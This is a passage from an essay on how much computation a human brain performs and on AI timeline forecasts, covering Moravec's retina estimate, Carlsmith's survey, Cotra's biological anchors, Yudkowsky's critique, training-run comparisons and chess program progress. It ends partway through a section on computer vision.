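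David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London described that network in 2020. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron in the cortex, which treats the neuron's dendrites, its branching input fibres, as many separate electrical compartments. They sent random signals into the model's synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The successful network had seven layers of 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage.

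The size of the network determines its cost. For each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, and the other six layers do the same with 128 inputs:

(1,278 × 35 × 128) + (6 × 128 × 35 × 128) = 9.2 million

Each of these steps is a multiplication and an addition, so simulating one neuron takes about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond, or nearly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for an average neuron. If every neuron needed such a network, his figure for the brain would be too low by a factor of about ten million.

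The difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed it from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could copy the model. NMDA receptors let through more or less current depending on the local voltage, so inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread out.

There are several reasons not to multiply this result by 10^11. The researchers described the network's size as an upper limit and expected that a smaller network might work. They also copied a model of a neuron, because nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living one. And they chose a large cortical cell, but most of the brain's neurons are small cells with few synapses. If only the roughly 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum needed such a network, the total would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

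Other models of dendrites need much less computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect this. A dendrite is a branching tree, so a neuron can't have more branches than inputs. Suppose a simple neuron adds 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a firing rule that takes 10, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron first divides its inputs among ten branches, and each branch applies its own rule, the total is 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold. But the argument assumes that the program already processes every input at every time step. In a program that saves computation by processing only spikes, the branches could still add a lot to the total.

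Predicting a neuron's behavior may also take more computation than the neuron contributes to thought. Carlsmith pointed out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron a task that seems to need a large network, such as telling handwritten digits apart. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the high figures.

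### Imitating a function or its parts

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10^43 for one of the behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and a model that includes the cells' chemistry, at 10^25.

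Moravec could accept all these figures and keep his own, because his assumed that the brain would be imitated in less detail. Computer chips show how much this can reduce the computation needed. The V100, a graphics chip that Carlsmith used as an example, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that can each switch about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might budget one FLOP for every switch and conclude that imitating it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip itself performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

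To save computation by not modelling each neuron, a programmer has to know what the neurons do together. In the stomach of a crab, about 30 neurons produce a rhythm that controls the muscles. Carlsmith thought that a program could probably generate the rhythm without modelling any neurons. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told him that its biological details also let it change smoothly from one pattern to another, which most computer models of it can't do. A programmer who copied only the rhythm would leave out this ability and might not notice.

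The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. A shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change everything. The methods revealed patterns in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

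So Moravec's reply is sound as a claim about how much computing power is enough, but for most of the brain nobody can yet use it to write the program. Some signs suggest that the saving could be large. In recordings from small networks of thousands of neurons, the cells vary together so closely that about ten numbers describe most of their activity. The brain may use many unreliable cells to represent one quantity, which a computer could store as a single number. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further work.

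### Energy and communication

Physics limits how much computation a brain can do, and this limit can be calculated without understanding neurons. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, according to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Jared Kaplan discussed with Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*. In 2016, Sandberg used this minimum to calculate that a 20-watt brain can do at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. He took the minimum at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, but the usual formula gives about 3 × 10^-21, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

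The real figure is probably far lower. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times more energy per bit than the minimum. If all of the brain's 20 watts were used this inefficiently, it would handle roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. This is close to Carlsmith's range for FLOP/s, although a bit is not a FLOP. The limit also doesn't strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because a computer may need many FLOPs to imitate a physical process that uses very little energy. Carlsmith still thought the brain's tasks were unlikely to require more than the limit allows.

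Another method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses a benchmark called traversed edges per second, which measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links a second. The computers that AI Impacts examined did about 590 FLOPs for every link they could follow. At that ratio, the brain's rate is equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

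This estimate overlaps with the synapse method. AI Impacts elsewhere estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and that neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. Multiplying those figures gives exactly its range for links. The higher result in FLOP/s therefore comes entirely from the factor of 590, which reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in a few computers. A brain may need much less arithmetic for each message.

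The method does help in judging hardware, because a computer with enough FLOP/s can still be too slow if data doesn't reach its processors in time. A computer can also run out of memory. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapse strengths in his brain simulation, a hundred times the memory Moravec estimated for a brain. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. Moravec's guess of one byte per synapse looks reasonable compared with measurements. One study found at least 4.7 bits, while others suggest that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

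### What the retina does besides finding edges

Moravec's calculation for the retina covers only edge and motion detection. But the human retina has about 20 types of ganglion cell, its output cells, and neuroscientists have found that it performs several other computations, some of which Carlsmith listed. The retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, which compensates for the delay in turning light into nerve signals. It can signal when a regularly flashing light misses a flash. It suppresses vision during the eyes' quick jumps from one point to another. It also adjusts to the level of light, which varies by a factor of about a billion over a day, although a neuron's firing rate can vary by a factor of only about a hundred.

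These discoveries make Moravec's figure incomplete, but some of the missing functions may require little computation. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that a model with only three variables can capture how the retina adapts to light.

Artificial networks trained to predict the ganglion cells' spikes suggest that simulating a retina takes much more computation. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues recorded from salamander retinas responding to natural images and trained a three-layer network on the results. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared with 0.8 between the cells' responses to repeated showings of the same images. Eleanor Batty and colleagues used a different kind of network on primate retinas and explained about 80% of the explainable variation in the cells' responses.

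The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict one cell's response. Most of this computation processes the image and can be shared among cells, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 22.4 billion. The computation per cell is therefore 20 billion FLOP/s if the network predicts one cell, but about 9 million if it predicts 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure, rounded to 10^7, so a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s. His estimate based on the primate network was 10^14. Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions per second is 10,000 to 100,000 times lower.

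Much of that gap probably comes from the networks' inefficiency. Their designers wanted accurate predictions and didn't look for the smallest network that would do the retina's job. The salamander network takes in a black-and-white picture of 50 by 50 points. With about half as much computation, an image classifier can name the objects in ten colour pictures a second, each with 60 times as many input values. It would be surprising if the retina's early processing needed more computation than the classifier does. Simpler models also do fairly well. Meister described one whose predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real responses to a natural film, compared with a correlation of 85 to 90% between the real responses to repeated showings.

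Barak Pearlmutter, another of Carlsmith's experts, expected that Moravec was right about how much computation edge and motion detection take in robot vision. If so, the other functions would have to take at least 10,000 times as much to justify the networks' figures. Carlsmith treated those figures as only weak evidence that his own range is too low.

### Scaling up with modern counts

Moravec's scaling factor of 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, now looks much too large. Sarpeshkar gives the human retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, so its volume is 0.4 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 4,000 times as large. A retina of this size would weigh 0.4 grams, compared with the 0.02 grams that Moravec used.

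With the corrected size, Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 instructions per second for the brain, which is 25 times lower than his published figure. It also nearly settles his disagreement with Sandberg about whether to compare volumes or neurons, because Sandberg's ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 includes 4,000. The estimates below, adapted from those Carlsmith collected, show what each basis for scaling does to each figure for the retina:

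| Basis | Scaling factor | Moravec's retina (10^9) | Salamander network (10^13) | Primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume or weight, with Sarpeshkar's retina | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume, with Moravec's retina | 100,000 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
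| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Scaling from the retina to the brain by synapse count is the only method that still gives Moravec's 10^14 when the larger figure for the retina's size is used. It also fits his reply to Sandberg, in which he gave more weight to neurons with more synapses. However, the figure of about a billion synapses in the retina is poorly documented, and Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar got it.

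Another problem with counting neurons is that they are very unevenly distributed. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum weighs about 154 grams, about a tenth of the brain's weight. It has about 450 million neurons per gram, compared with about 13 million in the rest of the brain.

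If computing power is proportional to the number of neurons, the cerebellum does 80% of the brain's computing. Leaving it out would lower the scaling factor from 860 to 170, assuming the retina has 100 million neurons. If computing power is proportional to volume, leaving out the cerebellum lowers the estimate by only about a tenth. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with few synapses, and the whole structure uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. This supports Moravec's view that a small neuron shouldn't count for as much as a large one.

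A few people have no cerebellum, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected. But these people often have trouble controlling their movements, so someone building a robot has less reason to leave out the cerebellum than someone building a program to write essays.

Scaling up by any of these ratios assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. Its circuits have fewer connections than those of the cortex, its signals run mostly in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience. Because of learning, the rest of the brain may therefore take more computation to imitate for its size. Still, several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and Meister did not think it was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits.

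### Networks that recognise pictures

Another estimate can start from artificial networks, some of which do tasks that the visual cortex does. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 has the right answer among its five best guesses about 95% of the time. A person who took a similar test scored 94.9%. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, or about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second.

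Using this to estimate the whole brain's computation requires assuming what share of the brain's work the classifier does. If it replaced the whole visual cortex, and the visual cortex were a tenth of the brain, as Moravec supposed, the brain would need only 10^11 FLOP/s. That is clearly too low, because people also use their eyes to judge distances, follow moving things, and see whether a cup is within reach. For the brain's total to be 10^15 FLOP/s, labelling pictures would have to be a hundred-thousandth of its work, and nobody has a way to measure that share.

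Recordings from the visual cortex show why the share is hard to find. Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The picture the monkey saw accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in those the average was about 28%. A classifier's internal features predicted roughly half of that 28%, or about a seventh of the total variation. Some of the rest may be noise, but in mice the same area also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

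In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made a broader comparison, using neural networks for vision, speech recognition and translation. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Carlsmith concluded only that the vision networks are some evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

### How many years the disagreement is worth

Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude. The wider dispute covers about nine, from 10^12 for scaling Moravec's retina estimate by neuron count to 10^21 for modelling every neuron as a trained network. Moravec's published figure is nearer the low end, and it has held up better than the inputs he used. He underestimated the retina's size, which inflated his figure for the brain, but he also left out some of the retina's work, which reduced it.

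How much these differences change a forecast depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every year, as Moravec assumed in the late 1990s, a tenfold difference shifts the forecast by 3.3 years. At the slower rate he gave in 1976, it shifts by five years. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that matching the brain's communication cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and expected that to fall below $100 in seven to fourteen years, or a little over four years for each factor of ten.

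In 2020 a V100 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10^13. From that starting point, $1,000 would buy enough processing speed for a brain in these years:

| FLOP/s required | Price halves every year | Price falls tenfold every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10^14 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 10^15 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 10^17 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10^21 | 2047 | 2060 |

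These dates count only processors at their top speed, not memory or the rest of the computer. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range changes the date by 13 to 20 years, while using his central figure instead of Moravec's changes it by three to five. A laboratory with more money could have bought the same speed sooner. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. Even if the top of Carlsmith's range is right, at least one computer has had the brain's processing speed since then, but no program that could do everything a brain does.

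## What it costs to find the program by search and learning

On the quantity view, someone with a computer as fast as a brain but no program for it can find the program by trial and error. This search also takes computing power, which Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second does not include.

The closest he came to a price for learning was the factory computer of his 1998 article, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor. Moravec didn't say how long the training would take, though he mentioned that the text and speech programs of the 1990s had needed months or years. Suppose the robot has a human-equivalent processor, so the factory computer runs at 10^17 instructions per second, and suppose it trains for a year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds:

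10^17 × 3.2 × 10^7 = 3.2 × 10^24 instructions

The robot's own processor would need a thousand years to do that much computing. But if the manufacturer copies the results into a million robots, that comes to about nine hours of computing per robot. Animals can't divide the work this way, because each has to learn for itself.

Moravec had tried something similar on a small scale. In his exchange with Hanson, he recalled running learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays. If 36 machines of 20 MIPS ran for two weeks, they executed about 9 × 10^14 instructions, roughly one four-billionth of the factory's total for a year.

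The factory figure covers only training a design that somebody already knows will learn. It leaves out the designs that people try and abandon, which might account for most of the resources that trial and error requires.

### What evolution's experiments would cost

Moravec relied on his count of at most 10^18 survival experiments in evolution to estimate the whole search. He told Hanson that engineers had already done much of the same work, but he didn't explain how he got 10^18 or how much computing one experiment would take.

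His other figures give a rough estimate of the computation required. In his 2004 note, Moravec equated a guppy's brain with about a billion operations per second. A guppy that lives for a year performs about 3 × 10^16 operations, so 10^18 guppies perform 3 × 10^34. The factory computer would take ten billion years to do that many. If every experiment were a 30-year human life instead, the total would be about 10^41 operations.

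Engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution. They can discard a robot that falls over in its first second instead of waiting a lifetime to see whether it reproduces. They also look at why it fell, so the next change to the design isn't random. But the more their search differs from evolution's, the less we can infer from evolution's total about how much computation theirs will need.

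### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much fuller attempt to estimate training compute from running compute. She asked how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI (TAI), one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and adjusted each for how well engineers' methods compare with nature's.

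Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows into a productive adult. She took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the central figure from Carlsmith's survey, and a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra didn't think engineers could match a child's efficiency, so she multiplied this by about a thousand, which she admitted was somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that artificial networks need far more experience than people. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. A baby may also have a head start from evolution, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like.

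That gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, which she thought was too low. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and many companies could have afforded a run hundreds of times larger. She argued that if such a run could transform the economy, somebody would probably have done it already. She therefore reduced the probability of amounts below 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28. This argument works only if companies knew what a larger run would achieve, and in 2020 few of them could have known.

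The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical animal in that history was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Neurons have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

This happens to equal the computation needed for Moravec's 10^18 experiments if each is a human life, but the two counts have little in common. She assumes that a thousand times as many animals are alive at any moment as Moravec allowed for the whole of evolution. He may have been counting only larger animals.

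Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought researchers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and a less noisy test of which designs are better, since an animal with an excellent brain can still die by chance. But her estimate leaves out evolution before true neurons. It also counts only the computation in the animals' nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate their environment. She thought there was about a 10% chance that training would take more computation than she estimated for evolution.

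### Between a lifetime and evolution

Cotra gave the most weight to estimates based on how much data artificial networks need. They multiply three quantities:

training compute = running compute per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

She assumed that running the network would take 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient. The number of lessons depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has to learn. She assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

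Her biggest source of uncertainty was what she called the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A robot reaching for a cup gets that feedback within seconds, but one managing a household might buy the wrong food for weeks before getting any.

With lessons of about 32 seconds, her median is 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^13 lessons. These are her medians for all the anchors:

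| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times the computation of growing up | 10^27, raised to 10^28 |
| Neural network, short lessons | 1 second to 17 minutes each | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 17 minutes to 12 days each | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long lessons | 9 hours to 32 years each | 10^38 |
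| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The number of lessons creates a difficulty for robots that more computing power doesn't remove. At 32 seconds each, 3 × 10^13 lessons take 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years. A program that learns from text can get through that many lessons much faster than a person could, because researchers can run it as fast as their computers allow, but a robot in a real kitchen has to wait for the water to boil. A million robots practising around the clock would need 30 years, unless they could learn most of their skills from simulations or recordings.

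The genome anchor is relevant to Moravec's argument that a short genome can grow into a large brain. Cotra assumed a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. She doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations, while a parameter in an ordinary network takes part in 1 to 100 each time the network runs. They would have to discover something that works as well as the genome's way of building a brain.

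She also tested the genome anchor with an argument like McCarthy's about the photograph. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the anchor should also give the cost of a mouse-sized network that learns a new video game within an hour. That cost came to only $2.25 million, yet nobody had such a network in 2020 despite various attempts. She took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

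### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Moravec's 10^18 experiments and the evolution anchor both depend on the assumption that evolution on Earth was a typical search. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom challenged this assumption in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, and would see that evolution succeeded there even if it fails on almost every other planet. Its success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that success was likely.

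Suppose intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in a million. An engineer who repeated evolution from the start would expect to need about a million attempts, and the computation required would rise from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. If intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in 10^20, the total would be 10^61 FLOP. People on a planet where it did arise would calculate 10^41 from their own planet's history, whatever the odds.

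Intelligence that evolved separately in other animals answers part of this. People were bound to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they weren't bound to find intelligent octopuses. If the evolution of a problem-solving brain from a simple net of nerves were a one-in-a-million accident, we wouldn't expect it to have happened in a second lineage, and much of the intelligence of crows evolved separately too. So Moravec's examples are better evidence than the existence of people.

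The examples of separate evolution leave two gaps. First, octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the examples can't show how lucky the first neurons were. This wouldn't matter if a neuron were only a switch, which engineers already have, but it would matter a great deal if the lucky part was the way neurons learn, because engineers are looking for a good learning procedure. Second, only one lineage went on to build a technological culture, so the examples don't show how likely that step was. Separate evolution therefore supports the earlier stages of Moravec's plan, robots with the abilities of a lizard or a small mammal, better than the last stage.

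### Why should a machine need what a brain needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks none of these totals can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. His 2021 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses Moravec as its first example. The essay is an imaginary conversation, and Yudkowsky invented the lines he gives to Moravec.

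Yudkowsky's main argument is that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power a builder with that knowledge needs. Moravec could plot the first, but nobody could plot the other two. Yudkowsky thinks someone who knew exactly what they were doing could build a mind as capable as a person's with less computing than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A processor can do a billion steps a second, one after another, and some tasks take far less computing that way.

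Yudkowsky compares Moravec's reasoning to an argument about electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that this difference is harder to see only because nobody knows how a brain uses computation.

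The analogy is too strong for the retina, because Moravec could compare it with programs that did roughly the same job, but the objection holds for the rest of the brain. Still, it was a shortage of computing power, not of 20 watts of electricity, that could make a robot take five hours to cross a room. That scarcity is a good reason to track computing power, but it doesn't establish how much will be enough.

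Yudkowsky applies the same objection to estimates of training compute. He imagines somebody who admits that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain, and who counts evolution's computation instead, getting about 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky calls this nearly the same mistake, since engineers won't search as evolution did. He adds that the estimate was bound to be too high, because repeating evolution appeals to people as a method that requires no idea of how to design a mind, and anyone who learns a little about that will find a method that needs less computation. He expects AI builders to bypass Cotra's enormous training runs in the same way.

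So his objection doesn't imply that AI is far off. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's report gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, while Yudkowsky expects it sooner. He once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, defends the anchors in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). He accepts most of the specific weaknesses that people have pointed out to him but still finds the method useful for setting limits. For example, if 10^41 FLOP was enough for blind evolution, engineers, who can work deliberately, should need less.

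That use of the numbers is easier to defend, but the limits are loose. They differ by fourteen factors of ten, from 10^27 to 10^41, which is 46 years of progress if the price of computing halves every year and 70 years if it falls tenfold every five years. The upper limit also fails if evolution on Earth was very lucky, and the lower one fails if somebody invents a learning procedure better than a child's.

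### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

*Mind Children* forecasts that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. The section that discusses the forecast is titled "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which means 2028, counting from 1988. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says the book projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts", but the book doesn't give that date for intelligent machines.

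In 2004 Moravec gave a similar account, writing that the book had predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. He remembered a different price from the one in the book, but neither the book nor his recollection gives 2010 as the year of human-level AI. In 1978, when he was matching stages of technology to stages of evolution, he had given 2010 as the year for truly smart machines.

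The hardware part of the forecast did well. Moravec reported in his 2004 note that by the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second, and that Virginia Tech had built one for about six million dollars. Without the 2010 date, an essay from 2021 can't count *Mind Children* as a failed prediction. The clearest failed prediction in the essay is then Yudkowsky's own forecast of 2020, which he made as a teenager in 1999.

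The mistake about the date doesn't make Moravec's reasoning sound. *Mind Children* also says that a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only 20 years. That assumes the date depends on the price of hardware, which is the step Yudkowsky rejects. By 1999 Moravec gave robots until 2050 to start rivalling human intelligence, but he still had no estimate of how much computing the search would take.

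### A lifetime and a training run

Companies have since carried out training runs large enough to compare with a human life. By Moravec's last estimate, a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, and 30 years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

10^14 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^23 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI systems, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That is about 5,000 lifetimes. An instruction and a FLOP are different units, so the ratio could easily be several times larger or smaller, but the disagreement about the brain matters much more:

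| Brain's speed (operations per second) | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^14, Moravec's figure | 10^23 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 |

The training run used more computation than a human lifetime for every estimate in Carlsmith's plausible range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. A lifetime uses more only if every neuron needs its own large network, as in the last row. The run used about half of Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor, 10^27 FLOP, but only a twenty-thousandth of her median for short lessons.

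Running a finished model takes far less. Most leading companies don't publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

37 billion × 2 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token

At ten tokens a second, faster than most people read, the model runs on 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Long documents add to this. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the network also has to work out how to adjust its parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

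3 × 7.4 × 10^10 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost exactly the amount of computation Moravec's factory computer would do in a year, and about what a brain would do in 35 lifetimes by his figure. But the model is much smaller than the robot mind he envisioned. At ten tokens a second, it would have to run for about 140,000 years to use as much computation as its training did, compared with a thousand years for the robot. For this kind of program, Moravec guessed the right size for the training run but greatly underestimated how large it would be relative to the computation needed to run the program.

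The comparison rules out one simple version of the quantity view, that a learning program becomes humanlike once it has used as much computation as a child's brain does while growing up. If Moravec's figure for the brain is about right, training Grok 4 took thousands of times more, and it didn't produce a household robot. The comparison doesn't show that a larger training run would fail, or that the same computation would fail if it were used to learn from a robot's experience. A model that runs on a hundredth of a brain's computing power may also be too small, however long it trains.

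The estimate for Grok 4 also leaves out some of the computing that went into the search. It doesn't count the earlier models and failed experiments that taught engineers how to train Grok 4, or the part of the search that the engineers did in their own heads. By Moravec's figures, if 100,000 people work 2,000 hours a year for 20 years, their brains perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations on the job, nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4.

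The people who wrote the text these models train on had also already done much of the learning. A person reading at the speed Cotra assumed would need about 5,000 lifetimes to read DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens, whereas a child can learn to clear a table without reading any of them.

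## Did later advances in chess, vision and language come from power or from ideas?

Running old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones, can help show whether advances came from power or from ideas. This test works best in chess, because match results put all programs on the same rating scale, regardless of how they work.

### Chess

Chess programs search the tree of possible moves, and the idea that made deep searches affordable is as old as AI itself. In 1956 McCarthy suggested it to Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer, who was not convinced. The method, now called alpha-beta pruning, stops examining a move once it has found one reply that refutes it. If every position offers b legal moves, a full search d half-moves deep covers b^d positions. With pruning and a good guess about which moves to try first, it covers only about 2 × b^(d/2). A chess position offers about 35 legal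 moves on average, so for Deep Blue's fourteen half-moves the numbers are:

without pruning: 35^14 ≈ 4 × 10^21 positions

with pruning: 2 × 35^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 positions

A computer examining 200 million positions a second would need about 650,000 years for the full search and 11 minutes for the pruned one. Other tricks, such as remembering positions already examined, shorten the pruned search to the few minutes a player has for a move.

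The same formulas give the search depth possible with pruning or computing power alone, for a program that uses 16,000 instructions per position and three minutes per move. With pruning, a 1-MIPS computer would search about five half-moves ahead. If we treat its FLOPs as instructions, the supercomputer Fugaku would search about ten without pruning, still four fewer than Deep Blue. So chess programmers had their most valuable idea 41 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and after that they mostly needed faster computers.

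Programs kept improving as well. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Her estimates of hardware's share of that gain were noisy but consistent with about half. Michael Hippke (2020), in *Measuring Hardware Overhang*, estimated that Stockfish, a modern program, running on a 100-megahertz desktop processor from 1994 would match Deep Blue. He put the gain from better programming at about a hundredfold, or ten years of hardware progress.

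This seems to favour McCarthy, since the computer was already on sale in 1994 and only the program was missing. But Stockfish's programmers found their improvements by experiment. To test one small change, they run thousands of games on computers lent by volunteers, and they keep the change if the new version wins more often. Even if the finished program runs on a 1994 desktop, programmers may not have been able to find it using 1994 desktops.

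In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, replaced most of the human chess knowledge with learning. Its program AlphaZero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself, using 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games. It then beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The same program learned Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. This counts against part of Duch's objection, because he had expected Go to need a much more complex structure than chess. However, board games are still very different from the everyday thinking he also mentioned. Hippke found that neural networks for chess lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do, which suggests that replacing human knowledge with learning was less useful when computers were slower.

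### Vision

Neural networks later transformed computer vision. Infobae reports that Geoffrey Hinton was developing them at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, a few metres from Moravec's office, and that Moravec thought the work was a dead end. The journalist Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton for an article published in the winter of 1984, remembers his enthusiasm for "massive parallelism", meaning that all the nodes in a network could work at once. Few people shared that enthusiasm, and Hinton told Persuasion that almost everybody in the field then took logic as their model of thought.

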